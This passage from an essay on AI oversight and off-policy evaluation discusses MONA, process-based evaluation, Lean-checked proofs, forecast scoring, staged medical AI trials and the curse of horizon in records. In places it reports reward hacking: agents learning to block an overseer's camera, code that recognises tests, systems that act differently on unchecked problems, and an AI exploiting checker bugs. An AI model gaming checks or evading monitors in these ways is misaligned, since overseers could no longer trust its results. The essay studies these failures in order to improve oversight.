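### What MONA gives up

A system trained with MONA has no incentive to learn harmful strategies that the overseer cannot understand, but it will not learn good ones of that kind either. Farquhar and colleagues write that AlphaGo's 37th move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. They do not recommend MONA for the systems that existed when they wrote, whose failures did limited harm, but they think the trade-off is probably worth making for systems far beyond human ability.

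However, the overseer's skill does not strictly limit the system. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system maximising MONA's objective does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the reward that expert could expect to collect after the action. The system can also work faster than people, or find a new strategy and explain it to them.

How well MONA works depends heavily on the quality of the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this with the grid game. In data released by Farquhar and colleagues, agents blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning. Under MONA they never blocked it, and they did the job as intended 99.9% of the time. But the approval in those MONA runs came from a perfect solution to the game, which no real overseer would have. Heath replaced it with simple models trained on examples to predict good and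 bad behaviour. The best of the resulting agents never blocked the camera, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training might bring back the skill, the cheating or both.

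MONA also does nothing about single-step hacks. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues think such hacks are easier to catch, provided the overseer keeps the steps small enough to evaluate. The system still has an incentive to make each step look good to the overseer, so the method relies on explanations that may have been shaped to please the overseer.

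### Judging the adviser instead of the plan

An overseer who cannot follow a plan can still examine the process that produced it. In Carlsmith's example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate could read it (evaluating the output) or look into the professors who wrote it (evaluating the process). Most real evaluation does both. People who review a colleague's research, for instance, usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to do it well, but they may have much less evidence of this kind about an AI system.

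In Carlsmith's terms, a manager who reads the adviser's reasons for a launch is still mostly evaluating an output, because the adviser produced them. Evaluating the process would mean studying how the adviser behaves across many tasks, how its developers trained it and, where possible, what goes on inside it. Carlsmith describes this as a problem of generalisation. The overseer wants to know whether a system that does well where people can check its work will also do well where they can't. The answer matters more as people become less able to check the work directly.

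The firm could follow this advice by giving the adviser a hundred planning problems that its managers fully understand and checking how often the adviser's plans are sound. But the managers would still have to infer how it handles hard problems from how it handles easy ones, much as they have to infer the results of C from those of A and B when they use the old launches. A system that knew which problems people could check might also behave differently on the others. Carlsmith considers detecting and preventing this an especially important part of evaluating the process.

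### Whether reasoning is easier to judge

Ought's argument assumes that people can tell good reasoning from bad, but a long chain of reasoning can be harder to judge than a result. One reader of the essay objected that a system built to achieve a particular outcome in a particular environment may be easier to predict than an equally good system made of thousands of lines of human-written code. Both can fail on inputs chosen to break them, and such inputs are probably easier to generate automatically for the system that learned from outcomes. On this view, people with limited time for supervision may do better to spend it specifying the outcome more exactly.

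The programming task partly supports this objection. The held-back tests measured what the researchers cared about, so a model that had to pass them would have gained nothing by writing easy tests. But Farquhar and colleagues meant the task to represent work where people can judge the results only partly and depend on the system for the rest. In such work, nobody has good tests to hold back. The objection is therefore strongest where an overseer can define success exactly and measure it soon, and much weaker for a plan whose results will take ten years to appear.

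Another objection is that splitting a task into parts doesn't always make it easier to check. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if the job were split into many small pieces. Expert physicists might have the same trouble evaluating string theory from a system far ahead of them. Carlsmith also thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating work they can only think and argue about, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements last a very long time. This counts against Ought's first reason in particular, because overseers most need to judge without results when they evaluate long-range forecasts and policy plans, and people have had few results in those areas from which to learn which arguments to trust.

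Commercial pressure also works against process-based systems. Ought concedes that developers can almost always improve a system's score on any one measure by training the whole system on it, but the system's parts may then no longer make sense separately. Vision and language systems came to be trained this way. One reader of Ought's essay commented that developers would face strong pressure to do the same elsewhere. Another replied that developers have their own reason for caution, because a system optimised only for outcomes may fail in situations unlike those it learned from.

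### Foresight as an estimate of outcomes

A defender of off-policy evaluation can reply that foresight is itself an estimate of outcomes. A manager who approves a launch because it makes sense is predicting that it will sell. Farquhar and colleagues define ideal approval as the total reward expected if the best possible policy took over after the action, and they prove that MONA with such approval finds an optimal policy. That total is a value in the same sense as V(π). On this reply, an overseer's foresight is a mental model of outcomes, and nothing in the record corrects it when it is wrong. An overseer could even combine it with the record in an estimator.

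The reply is right about what foresight tries to estimate, but foresight and estimates from records fail on different plans. Estimates from records get worse as a plan departs from what people have done before, while foresight gets worse as a plan departs from what the overseer understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, so they had to rely on how earlier patients had fared. The firm might never have sold a product by subscription but still understand very well why customers would pay monthly for something they use up every month. AlphaGo's 37th move was hard to judge by either method because it was rare in human play and baffled experts.

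## The case for trying the plan or checking the result directly

Nobody needed to understand AlphaGo's 37th move to know who had won once the game was over. On a third view of oversight, this is the kind of evidence an overseer should look for. There are at least four situations in which an overseer can get around the gaps in a past record:

| What the overseer can do | What drops out of off-policy evaluation |
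|---|---|
| Compute the result of any proposal | The record of past decisions |
| Score proposals against an event they cannot influence | The missing counterfactual outcomes |
| Try the plan on a small scale | The need for coverage in the old record |
| Use the system's own track record | The importance weights, which all become 1 |

### Results that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Lean is a program that checks that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the earlier ones. It can do this for any such proof, so an overseer doesn't need a record of past proofs. A computer can then calculate r(x, a), the otherwise unknown average in the formula for a policy's value, for every action, even one that nobody has taken before.

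In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which its research system had found using an unreleased Anthropic model. The result implies that, on most inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with vastly fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) said he did not yet understand the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because experts had gone through it and understood it. With help from Anthropic's public models, some of those experts had already explained the proof for other researchers in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026).

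Certificates matter more when no expert understands the proof yet. A month earlier, OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results at once, some of them with Lean certificates. People had understood almost none of the proofs when Aaronson (2026) described them in *The Mathocalypse*. One of the certified results was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, called its construction "alien craziness". An overseer who approved only proofs that made sense on reading would probably have rejected this one.

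The checker itself can be wrong. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that past bugs in Lean's core allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs until someone fixes them. But until then nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had not survived.

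A certificate also covers only the statement that Lean checked, so people still have to work out what a correct result means for the decision they face. The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem rules out one kind of quantum advantage, which Aaronson and most colleagues already doubted, and has no effect on the best-known quantum algorithm for factoring numbers. Yet after the proof, a widely followed computer scientist posted that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead.

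The firm can check only part of its adviser's plan in this way. It can compute from price lists whether selling 1,000 products through C would fit its budget, but not whether anyone would buy them. A simulated market could estimate sales, but the estimate would come from an outcome model and could be wrong for the same reasons.

### Forecasts and decisions

A hurricane takes the same path whatever anyone forecasts. Let yᵢ be the path of storm i, and let s(a, yᵢ) be the error of a forecast a, such as the distance between the predicted and actual positions. Once the storm has passed, anyone can calculate this error for every possible forecast, including those that nobody issued. The average error of a forecasting policy over n storms is then

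V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ s(π(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where π(xᵢ) is the forecast it makes from what was known beforehand. There are no importance weights, because it doesn't matter which forecast the authorities used at the time. In the firm's table of launches, this would be like having every row completely filled in.

Forecasters can compare rival systems on the same storms. As Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models first predicted that it would head for southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle. The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

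One storm could be luck, but the model has also done well over whole seasons. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, in eNCA, 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Google DeepMind (2026) equates that gain to about a decade of progress in meteorology. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports that, up to 6 September, the model's five-day forecasts of storm tracks beat the US National Hurricane Center's official ones by as much as 30%. It only matched the official forecasts on storm strength, where a method that blends several models and corrects their biases did best.

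Forecasters can even score a system on storms that happened before it existed. The European weather centre's AI model badly underestimated the strength of storms, so in August 2026 its developers added a correction. They tested this on storms from 2025 and found that it cut the error to a third, according to Local 10. No forecaster had used the corrected model in 2025, but that made no difference to the test. (A test like this does require that the developers didn't tune the correction to the same storms.)

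Unlike a storm forecast, an evacuation plan changes what happens to people. If officials evacuate a town and nobody dies there, they know the result of evacuating but not how many people would have died at home. They can score a forecast of the storm's path without knowing this, but to judge the evacuation they need to know it, along with how many people would have left anyway and how many were harmed on the roads.

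Even a forecast becomes partly a decision once people act on it. Lowry says the National Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because a forecast that keeps swinging is hard to use when planning a large evacuation. DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September, but its predictions jumped around far more than the official ones. The model with the smallest average error may not be the best to publish, and past storm tracks alone aren't enough to determine which model is best.

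Some of the firm's questions also call for forecasts. For example, the adviser may favour C because it expects delivery prices to fall. The firm is too small to affect those prices, so the managers can check the accuracy of the adviser's past price forecasts. A good record would support one assumption behind the plan, though customers might still dislike C.

### Trying a plan in stages

When a result depends on the action, the overseer can take the action a few times and watch what happens. This can be much more informative than a long record of other actions. The overseer could not tell from the 1,000 old launches whether C succeeds 90% or 10% of the time, but five trial launches would probably be enough. The chance that at least three of the five succeed is about 99% if C's success rate is 90%, and about 1% if it is 10%.

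Smaller differences take more trials to detect. Suppose the firm sells 50 randomly chosen products through C and 35 succeed, a rate of 70%. This is nine points better than the managers' 61%, but the lower bound on the gain at 95% confidence is about minus two points. If the firm approves a new policy only when this bound is above zero, it would need about 80 launches in total at the same success rate. Researchers in off-policy evaluation accept that such trials are valuable. Li and colleagues add small experiments to their logs, as do Jin and Syrgkanis.

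Utah is using staged trials for AI systems that prescribe medicine. In a one-year pilot that began in October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians review its work in three stages, which *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The AI then issues prescriptions on its own, and a physician reviews them daily until the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a sample every week. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) counts prescriptions instead of patients, which makes little difference to the statistics.

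How much would the state learn if nobody came to harm? Suppose each patient independently has the same probability p of harm. The probability that n patients all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

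| Patients treated, none harmed | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even if 500 patients took a drug without harm, the true harm rate could still be 0.6%, or 600 people in every 100,000. If the rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no harm among the 500 would be 61%. That may be enough evidence for an acne cream, but it would be weak evidence that a potentially lethal drug is safe.

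During the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription, so those patients' results measure the AI and the physician together. If the 500 patients include these first 100, only 400 test the AI acting alone, and the bound for the AI alone rises slightly, to 0.75%. When a physician rejects a prescription, nobody finds out what it would have done to the patient, just as nobody finds out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

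The bound also applies only to patients like those in the trial, who are adults without severe acne. A treatment that harms people with a rare skin condition could easily pass all three stages if few of them signed up. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the company to the services in its approved proposal and requires all parties to approve any change to it in writing. Such rules help keep later patients and treatments similar to those already tested.

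### Agreement with reviewers

A reviewer's approval doesn't guarantee a good result. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, physicians might disagree with three or four of the first 100 prescriptions, and the disagreement alone wouldn't show whether the physicians or the AI was right.

In another Utah pilot, an AI from a company called Legion can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with enough of its decisions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which physicians review before any prescription reaches a pharmacy, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Legion must also send monthly reports on complaints and harm to patients' health.

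These conditions make sense if the physicians are better judges than the AI. If the AI is better, it could fail the conditions because it sometimes finds a treatment that the physicians would not have chosen. A stronger system may disagree with its reviewers more often both as it improves and as it goes wrong. The monthly health reports matter because the overseer needs patients' actual results to tell whether more disagreement means improvement or error.

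People can also disagree about who should judge a trial. An AI from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions in Utah since January 2026. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the state's medical licensing board thought it was best placed to judge whether the refills met the standard of care. Utah's Office of AI Policy declined to suspend the program after finding that it was "operating safely at the standard of care".

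### When a track record stops being on-policy

If a trial goes well, its results become the system's track record, which is on-policy evidence as long as the system and the kind of work stay the same. Every importance weight is then 1, so the effective sample size is the full number of cases.

An upgrade can make part of this record useless. Suppose the old version of the adviser ran 50 launches and 40 succeeded. The managers give the new version the same 50 briefs, and it makes the same choice for 45 of them, of which 38 succeeded. They don't know how its other five choices would have turned out, so it would have had between 38 and 43 successes out of 50 (76% to 86%). That range includes the old version's 80%, so the record can't show whether the upgrade is an improvement.

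With written plans, it is harder to tell whether two versions have made the same choice. Two launch plans might both recommend C but set different prices, and the managers would have to decide whether the difference matters.

Frequent upgrades make this worse. A firm that judges launches by three months of sales, and switches to a new model every month, would replace its model at least twice before the first results came in. It could keep the old model until the record was long enough, but it would then be using a weaker one. Weather forecasters have less of this problem because they can score a new model on old storms.

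Harder tasks make a past success rate a less reliable guide, even if the system stays the same. Suppose 36 of the adviser's 40 launches of familiar products succeeded, but only four of its ten launches of wholly new products did. The overall success rate is 80%. If the firm now wants to launch only new products, the relevant rate is 40%, based on just ten cases. If the next task is harder than anything the adviser has done, there are no relevant cases.

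### A few expensive checks

Overseers may also be able to judge plans that at first seem too hard to judge, if they put enough effort into each one. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that this will be the more common situation. People could eventually understand any one of an AI system's actions, but they don't have the resources to investigate them all. One example in the discussion below the essay is an AI that changes a program. A reviewer can judge whether the change is good or introduces a security hole by reading the new code, the tests and everything the AI did along the way, but this takes time.

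The essay compares this to finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards. Researchers can find them, but each one takes so long that they can't quickly test every new version of a defence. On this view, the problem is deciding how many actions to check and how much effort to put into checking each one. The essay uses *label* for the result of a check, such as a reward or a preference between two actions.

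Suppose the managers have 600 hours to check a random sample of the adviser's plans for serious flaws. If they need ten hours to be sure of finding a flaw, they can check 60 plans. If all 60 are sound, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of flawed plans. They could instead spend one hour on each of 600 plans. The value of that depends on how many flaws a quick check finds:

| Share of flaws that a one-hour check finds | Upper bound after 600 clean checks |
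|---|---|
| Half | 1% |
| One in ten | 5% |
| One in fifty | 25% |
| None | No bound |

The managers would do better with quick checks in the first row and with thorough ones in the third. To choose, they need to know how much a reviewer's accuracy improves with more time per check, and the essay calls for research on this. It also raises the question of how many labels very capable models will need in training. If larger models learn more from each example, developers might do best to produce far fewer labels and spend much more on each.

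The checks concern the system's own plans, so the overseer doesn't need an old record that covers them. But a label is still a judgement, and ten hours of study might not be enough to predict how customers will react. According to the essay, some actions could be too subtle to check even with a project's whole budget, but much of the risk will probably come earlier, from AI systems that are not far ahead of people. Hubinger instead treats the absence of any ground truth as central to the problem. The difference matters because adding checks doesn't help if none of them can find the flaw, as the last row of the table shows.

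Checks can also arrive too late. The essay treats slow labels as a separate problem from scarce ones, because an AI system may have to wait while a person reviews a dangerous action. Nolla Health advertises treatment in minutes, which is hard to offer if a physician must approve every prescription first. Reviewing prescriptions afterwards removes the wait, but a patient may have used the wrong cream by then.

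### Slow results, irreversible harm and plans with one attempt

Trials are least useful when results take a long time. The acne pilot ends in October 2027, so a side effect that appears after three years would come too late for any of its stages to detect. An overseer can watch for early signs instead, but then the trial measures only those signs. The firm would have the same problem if it approved C because of strong sales in the first month and customers returned the products in the second month.

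Starting small also gives little protection if a single failure could be catastrophic. To show with 95% confidence that a system causes a disaster less than once in 1,000 uses, an overseer would need about 3,000 uses without one. But if the true rate were one in 1,000, those 3,000 uses would have a 95% chance of including at least one disaster, so the overseer would probably learn that the system was unsafe by letting a disaster happen. Trials in a simulator or a sealed-off environment avoid this, provided the system behaves there as it would in real use.

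Some plans allow only one attempt. Suppose the adviser recommends that the firm close all its shops and sell everything through C. The managers can try C on 50 products first, but the shops would still be open during the trial, and customers who dislike C could buy something else there. After the shops close, those customers may go to a competitor, and the firm may not be able to get the buildings back.

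## Do a stronger system's plans fall outside the record?

A record has a gap wherever nobody tried an action, and the adviser's C falls into one. A long plan can also fall into a gap if every step is familiar but no launch combined them all. The usefulness of off-policy evaluation to an overseer depends largely on how often a stronger system's plans fall into these gaps and whether anything can make up for them.

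### Plans with many steps

When a plan consists of T decisions and the result comes at the end, the importance weight of a past case is the product of the weights of its decisions:

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | xₜ) / π₀(aₜ | xₜ), for t = 1 to T

Here xₜ is the situation before decision t, including whatever the earlier decisions led to. As before, the estimate is the average of each result times its weight.

Suppose the adviser makes ten decisions per launch, and at each one the managers made the adviser's choice half the time. The adviser always chooses the same action in the same situation, so a past launch gets a weight of zero if any choice differs. A launch that matches at all ten steps gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. About one launch in 1,024 matches, so a firm with records of 100,000 launches would have about 98 to learn from. With 20 decisions, about one launch in a million matches, and the firm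 would have a 9% chance of finding even one.

Coverage holds at every step of this example, since the managers took each of the adviser's actions half the time. The difficulty comes from multiplying, and it depends heavily on how similar the two policies are. These are the expected numbers of full matches among 100,000 launches:

| Chance of a match at each step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
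|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98 | 0.1 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 35,000 | 12,000 | 515 |
| 99% | 90,000 | 82,000 | 61,000 |

If some results arrive along the way, the evaluator can weight each one by only the decisions that came before it, because later decisions cannot have affected it. This often helps, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) gives a two-step example in which it raises the variance from 0.23 to 0.27. The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, the variance of plain importance sampling grows exponentially with the number of steps. Under further conditions, the variance of the refined versions grows only with the square of that number. If a plan's only result comes at the end, weighting by earlier decisions changes nothing, because every decision came before that result.

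### Processes that follow stable rules

An evaluator can avoid matching whole sequences if the process being evaluated is *Markov* and *time-invariant*. A process is Markov if the odds of what happens next depend only on the present situation and action. It is time-invariant if the same situation and action give the same odds at every step. A warehouse comes close to having both properties if the odds for next week's stock depend only on this week's stock and order, and customer demand follows the same pattern every week.

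Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out the best accuracy any method could achieve in the long run with and without these properties. Without them, evaluation over an unlimited horizon works only if the target policy is close to the logging policy. How close it must be depends on discounting, which means counting later results for less. Roughly, the weights must grow more slowly than discounting shrinks the results they multiply. When the policies agree half the time, the weights of matching cases double at each step, so results must lose more than half their importance with each step. When they agree 99% of the time, the weights grow by about 1% a step, so a discount slightly above 1% is enough. Past this limit, in some cases no amount of data makes the estimate reliable.

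A Markov process that changes over time has a similar limit. If a Markov process is time-invariant, evaluation can succeed for policies much further from the logged one, and even a single long record can be enough.

This is because the evaluator can now join pieces from different cases. In the 20-step example, 100,000 launches contain two million decisions, and about a million of them match the adviser's choice. Each match is evidence of what the adviser's action leads to in that situation, even if the managers did something else at the next step. The evaluator can then estimate the outcome of a whole course of decisions that no launch followed from start to finish.

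In *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, Mehrabi and Wager (2024) still require that the old policy had a reasonable chance of taking each of the new policy's actions. The situations that arise under the two policies have to overlap too. One of their examples is a queue in which the new policy makes customers arrive more often. Suppose staff were busy half the time under the old policy and would be busy 80% of the time under the new one. In the textbook model of a queue, a line of 10 people would become about 44 times as common, and a line of 20 almost 5,000 times. The old record would have very little data on long lines, which is where the new policy might go wrong.

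Mehrabi and Wager deal with such cases by capping the largest weights. They prove that the estimate still approaches the right value as the record grows, but more slowly when the overlap is very thin. Capping helps with situations that are rare in the record, but not with those absent from it.

### Whether open-ended plans qualify

Some of a firm's work fits these conditions fairly well. Restocking and routine price changes involve similar situations week after week, so the firm could use old records to get a useful estimate of the results of an adviser that handled them differently from the managers, even over long periods.

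The plan to close all the shops does not fit. Its effects depend on things a short description of the situation would leave out, such as how customers remember the last change or what a competitor has already started to build. The rules also change as the plan proceeds, because competitors respond and customers develop new habits. Once the shops have closed, the firm makes every later decision in a situation it has never been in, so even a familiar action, such as cutting a price, has no relevant past results.

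An evaluator can try to capture everything that matters by describing situations in more detail, but then few past situations will match. A coarser description gives more matches but is more likely to treat different situations as the same. Omer Gottesman and colleagues show how much can depend on the way situations are described in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, their 2018 study of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and used the groups to train a treatment policy. When they repeated the process with different random starting points for the sorting, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%.

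Any process becomes Markov if the description of the situation includes the entire history, but then no two situations are alike, so it isn't enough to ask whether an open-ended plan is Markov. An overseer would need a description that is complete enough to be accurate and simple enough to recur, and a one-off strategy may not have one.

### Sepsis and low blood pressure

Medicine provides the longest practical test of off-policy evaluation over many steps, because hospitals keep detailed records and doctors cannot freely experiment on patients. The sepsis study used records of 19,275 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The outcome was whether the patient survived.

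In a test group of 3,855 patients, Gottesman and colleagues found an average of 25 whose doctors had made every choice the learned policy would have made. These patients' stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. A policy can therefore agree with standard practice at every step and still have few complete matches, because doctors often depart from the most common action.

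The estimates were correspondingly poor. The true value had to lie between −100 and 100, but estimators that did not divide by the sum of the weights were wrong by many orders of magnitude. Dividing by that sum kept the estimates within a sensible range, but one estimator that did so ranked a policy of never giving either treatment above all the others, including the doctors' own.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and 40% of them die when treated, while 5% of mild cases die with or without treatment. Doctors treat every severe case and half of the mild ones, so their overall death rate is 22.5%. All the untreated patients in the record are mild cases, so dividing by the sum of the weights gives "never treat" a death rate of 5%. If 80% of severe patients would die without treatment, the true rate would be 42.5%. Dividing by the sum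 of the weights in effect assumes that severe patients would do as well without treatment as the mild ones did, whereas the plain estimator would have set their missing results to zero. A careful evaluator could tell from the average weight, which is 0.5, that the record covers only half of the new policy's choices.

Training on such records can produce the same mistake. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The record had almost no cases showing that leaving them untreated would have been worse.

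Informal ways of reading the record did no better. Earlier studies had plotted deaths against the gap between the dose a system recommended and the dose the patient got. Patients did best when the gap was zero, but this doesn't show that the system was right. Gottesman and colleagues got the same kind of curve for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never gave any. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so nearly any policy that mostly recommends small doses will look good. An overseer can make the same error by trusting a system because things went well when people happened to do what it would have done.

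A later study, *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), got much better coverage by limiting the decisions its system made. It used 15,653 intensive-care stays to study the treatment of dangerously low blood pressure. The researchers reduced the choice to four options: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. They then searched 102,844 points in time for groups of similar patients whom doctors had treated in different ways, and found 19. The system gave advice only for these groups and otherwise followed the doctors' usual practice.

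The effective sample sizes for three versions of the policy were 771, 785 and 705, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Other recent attempts with the same data reached a few hundred at most. All three versions had better estimated results than the doctors.

However, a system that recommends treatments only where doctors already disagree cannot propose one that none of them use. Two of the three versions recommended no treatment for the patients with the most severe low blood pressure. Doctors were divided over these patients, most of whom did badly regardless of treatment, and Zhang and colleagues thought the advice needed further study despite the better coverage. They made the policy simple enough for clinicians to inspect, partly because a promising estimate does not guarantee that a treatment is effective or even safe.

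### Medical studies since 2025

More recent work has mostly kept within what doctors already do. The 2026 study *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* restricted its recommendations to levels of herbal treatment that appeared in its records, to reduce extrapolation. Offering fewer actions also improves coverage. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) cut the 25 options for sepsis to nine for this reason in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*.

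Researchers can also shorten the horizon by having the policy make decisions less often. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used one step per day. At that rate, the average stay in the 2018 study, 13 four-hour periods, would come to two or three decisions. If a policy matched the doctors half the time, it would match them at every step for about one patient in 8,000 over 13 steps, but for one in eight over three. However, a daily policy cannot respond to a patient who gets worse within the day.

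The largest projected benefit comes from a 2025 study called OVISS, which used the records of more than 14,000 patients to find the best time to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock. According to the 2026 commentary *ABC’S of AI*, the study projected that the odds of death would have been 19% lower (plausible range 9% to 27%) if doctors had followed its model. Records can address this question well because doctors already start vasopressin at different times. But the reduction is still a projection, and a fairly modest unrecorded difference between patients who got the drug early and those who got it late could account for it.

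None of these recent studies treated new patients with its policy. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) set out to fix earlier methods that they thought were unreliable and could lead to overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations. Their study was also a simulation based on past records. The colitis study describes its policy as a source of hypotheses that still needs prospective trials, and the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes most such systems the same way.

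The medical evidence therefore shows how little data can remain after weighting and how to keep more of it. We can't judge from it how close the better estimates came to the truth, because that would require results from patients whom doctors treated according to the policy.

### Research ideas that nobody pursued

A research idea is closer to an open-ended plan than a drug dose is. In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) judged AI-generated ideas by what human researchers went on to do. Here the logging policy is the scientific community's choices of what to work on, and the target policy is the idea generator.

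Jiang used the language model Llama-3.3-70B to produce 200 ideas in ten areas of AI research. For half of them, the model could look up papers published before June 2023, while for the other half it received only the name of the topic. Jiang then compared each idea with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months, using a program that measures similarity of meaning. Each idea received the score of its best match, based on how often other papers cited that paper and whether it appeared at a leading conference. Ideas without a match scored zero.

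| | With retrieval | Without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas with at least one match | 81% | 42% |
| Average score from later papers | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Overall rating by an AI judge (out of 10) | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Novelty rating by the same judge | 6.68 | 7.11 |

The AI judge rated overall quality as almost equal, but the scores from later papers differed by a factor of 2.5. Among the ideas produced with retrieval, the ones the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never turn into real research.

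Missing coverage would produce the same pattern. If nobody pursued an idea within 30 months, the record contains no result for it, and scoring it as zero treats it as a failure. People are presumably least likely to have pursued novel ideas. Jiang acknowledges that the method may undervalue revolutionary ideas and that a zero does not prove an idea bad, but accepts this bias in order to measure whether ideas anticipate real trends.

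Gaps alone could account for the correlation. Of the 100 ideas made with retrieval, a reported 81 have a match. If 49 of those matched ideas were in the less novel half of the 100 and 32 were in the more novel half, the rank correlation between novelty and score would be about −0.30, even if novelty made no difference to the score of a matched idea.

The published figures also suggest that most of the gap between the two systems comes from how often their ideas have a match. Dividing each system's average score by its share of ideas with a match gives an average per matched idea of about 0.37 with retrieval and 0.28 without it, which narrows the gap from a factor of 2.5 to 1.3. Some of the remaining gap may come from the scoring rule, which takes the best of all matching papers and so favours ideas with many matches. When Jiang loosened the standard for a match until nearly all ideas had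 one, the two systems' average scores differed by only 10%.

Jiang's reading also has some merit. Many of the highly rated ideas without a match were grand and vague. One proposed a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI systems and received 8 out of 10 from the judge, but Jiang considers it too broad to be a publishable contribution. If most unmatched ideas were like this, low scores would often be fair. Looking only at ideas that do have a match would help distinguish the two explanations. If the judge is simply wrong about novelty, more novel ideas should score lower there too, whereas if coverage is the cause, the correlation should mostly disappear. The reported correlations mix matched and unmatched ideas, so they can't show which explanation is right.

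Another weakness of the test is that the model's training data may include some of the work it seemed to predict. That data ran until December 2023, six months after the cutoff for the papers the model could look up.

A match with an influential later paper is still decent evidence that an idea was worth pursuing, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence against it. In this test, 19% of the ideas generated with retrieval and 58% of those generated without it fell outside the record. These shares are the closest thing here to a measurement of how often coverage fails for open-ended proposals, but they depend on how similar a paper must be to count as a match. They also come from a model well behind those of late 2026. A stronger model might produce more ideas that nobody else has had, which would raise the shares, or better anticipate where a field is going, which would lower them.

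### Language models and agents

AI agents act through text, and two agents rarely write exactly the same thing. Researchers have tried to get around this by simulating what the record lacks or by comparing what texts mean.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* takes the first approach. Its method trains a *world model*, a program that learns from logged episodes how an environment responds to actions. The new agent then acts in this simulation, which returns an imitation of the next web page or search result after each action. The method needs no importance weights, but it assumes the simulation stays accurate when the new agent does things the old one seldom did.

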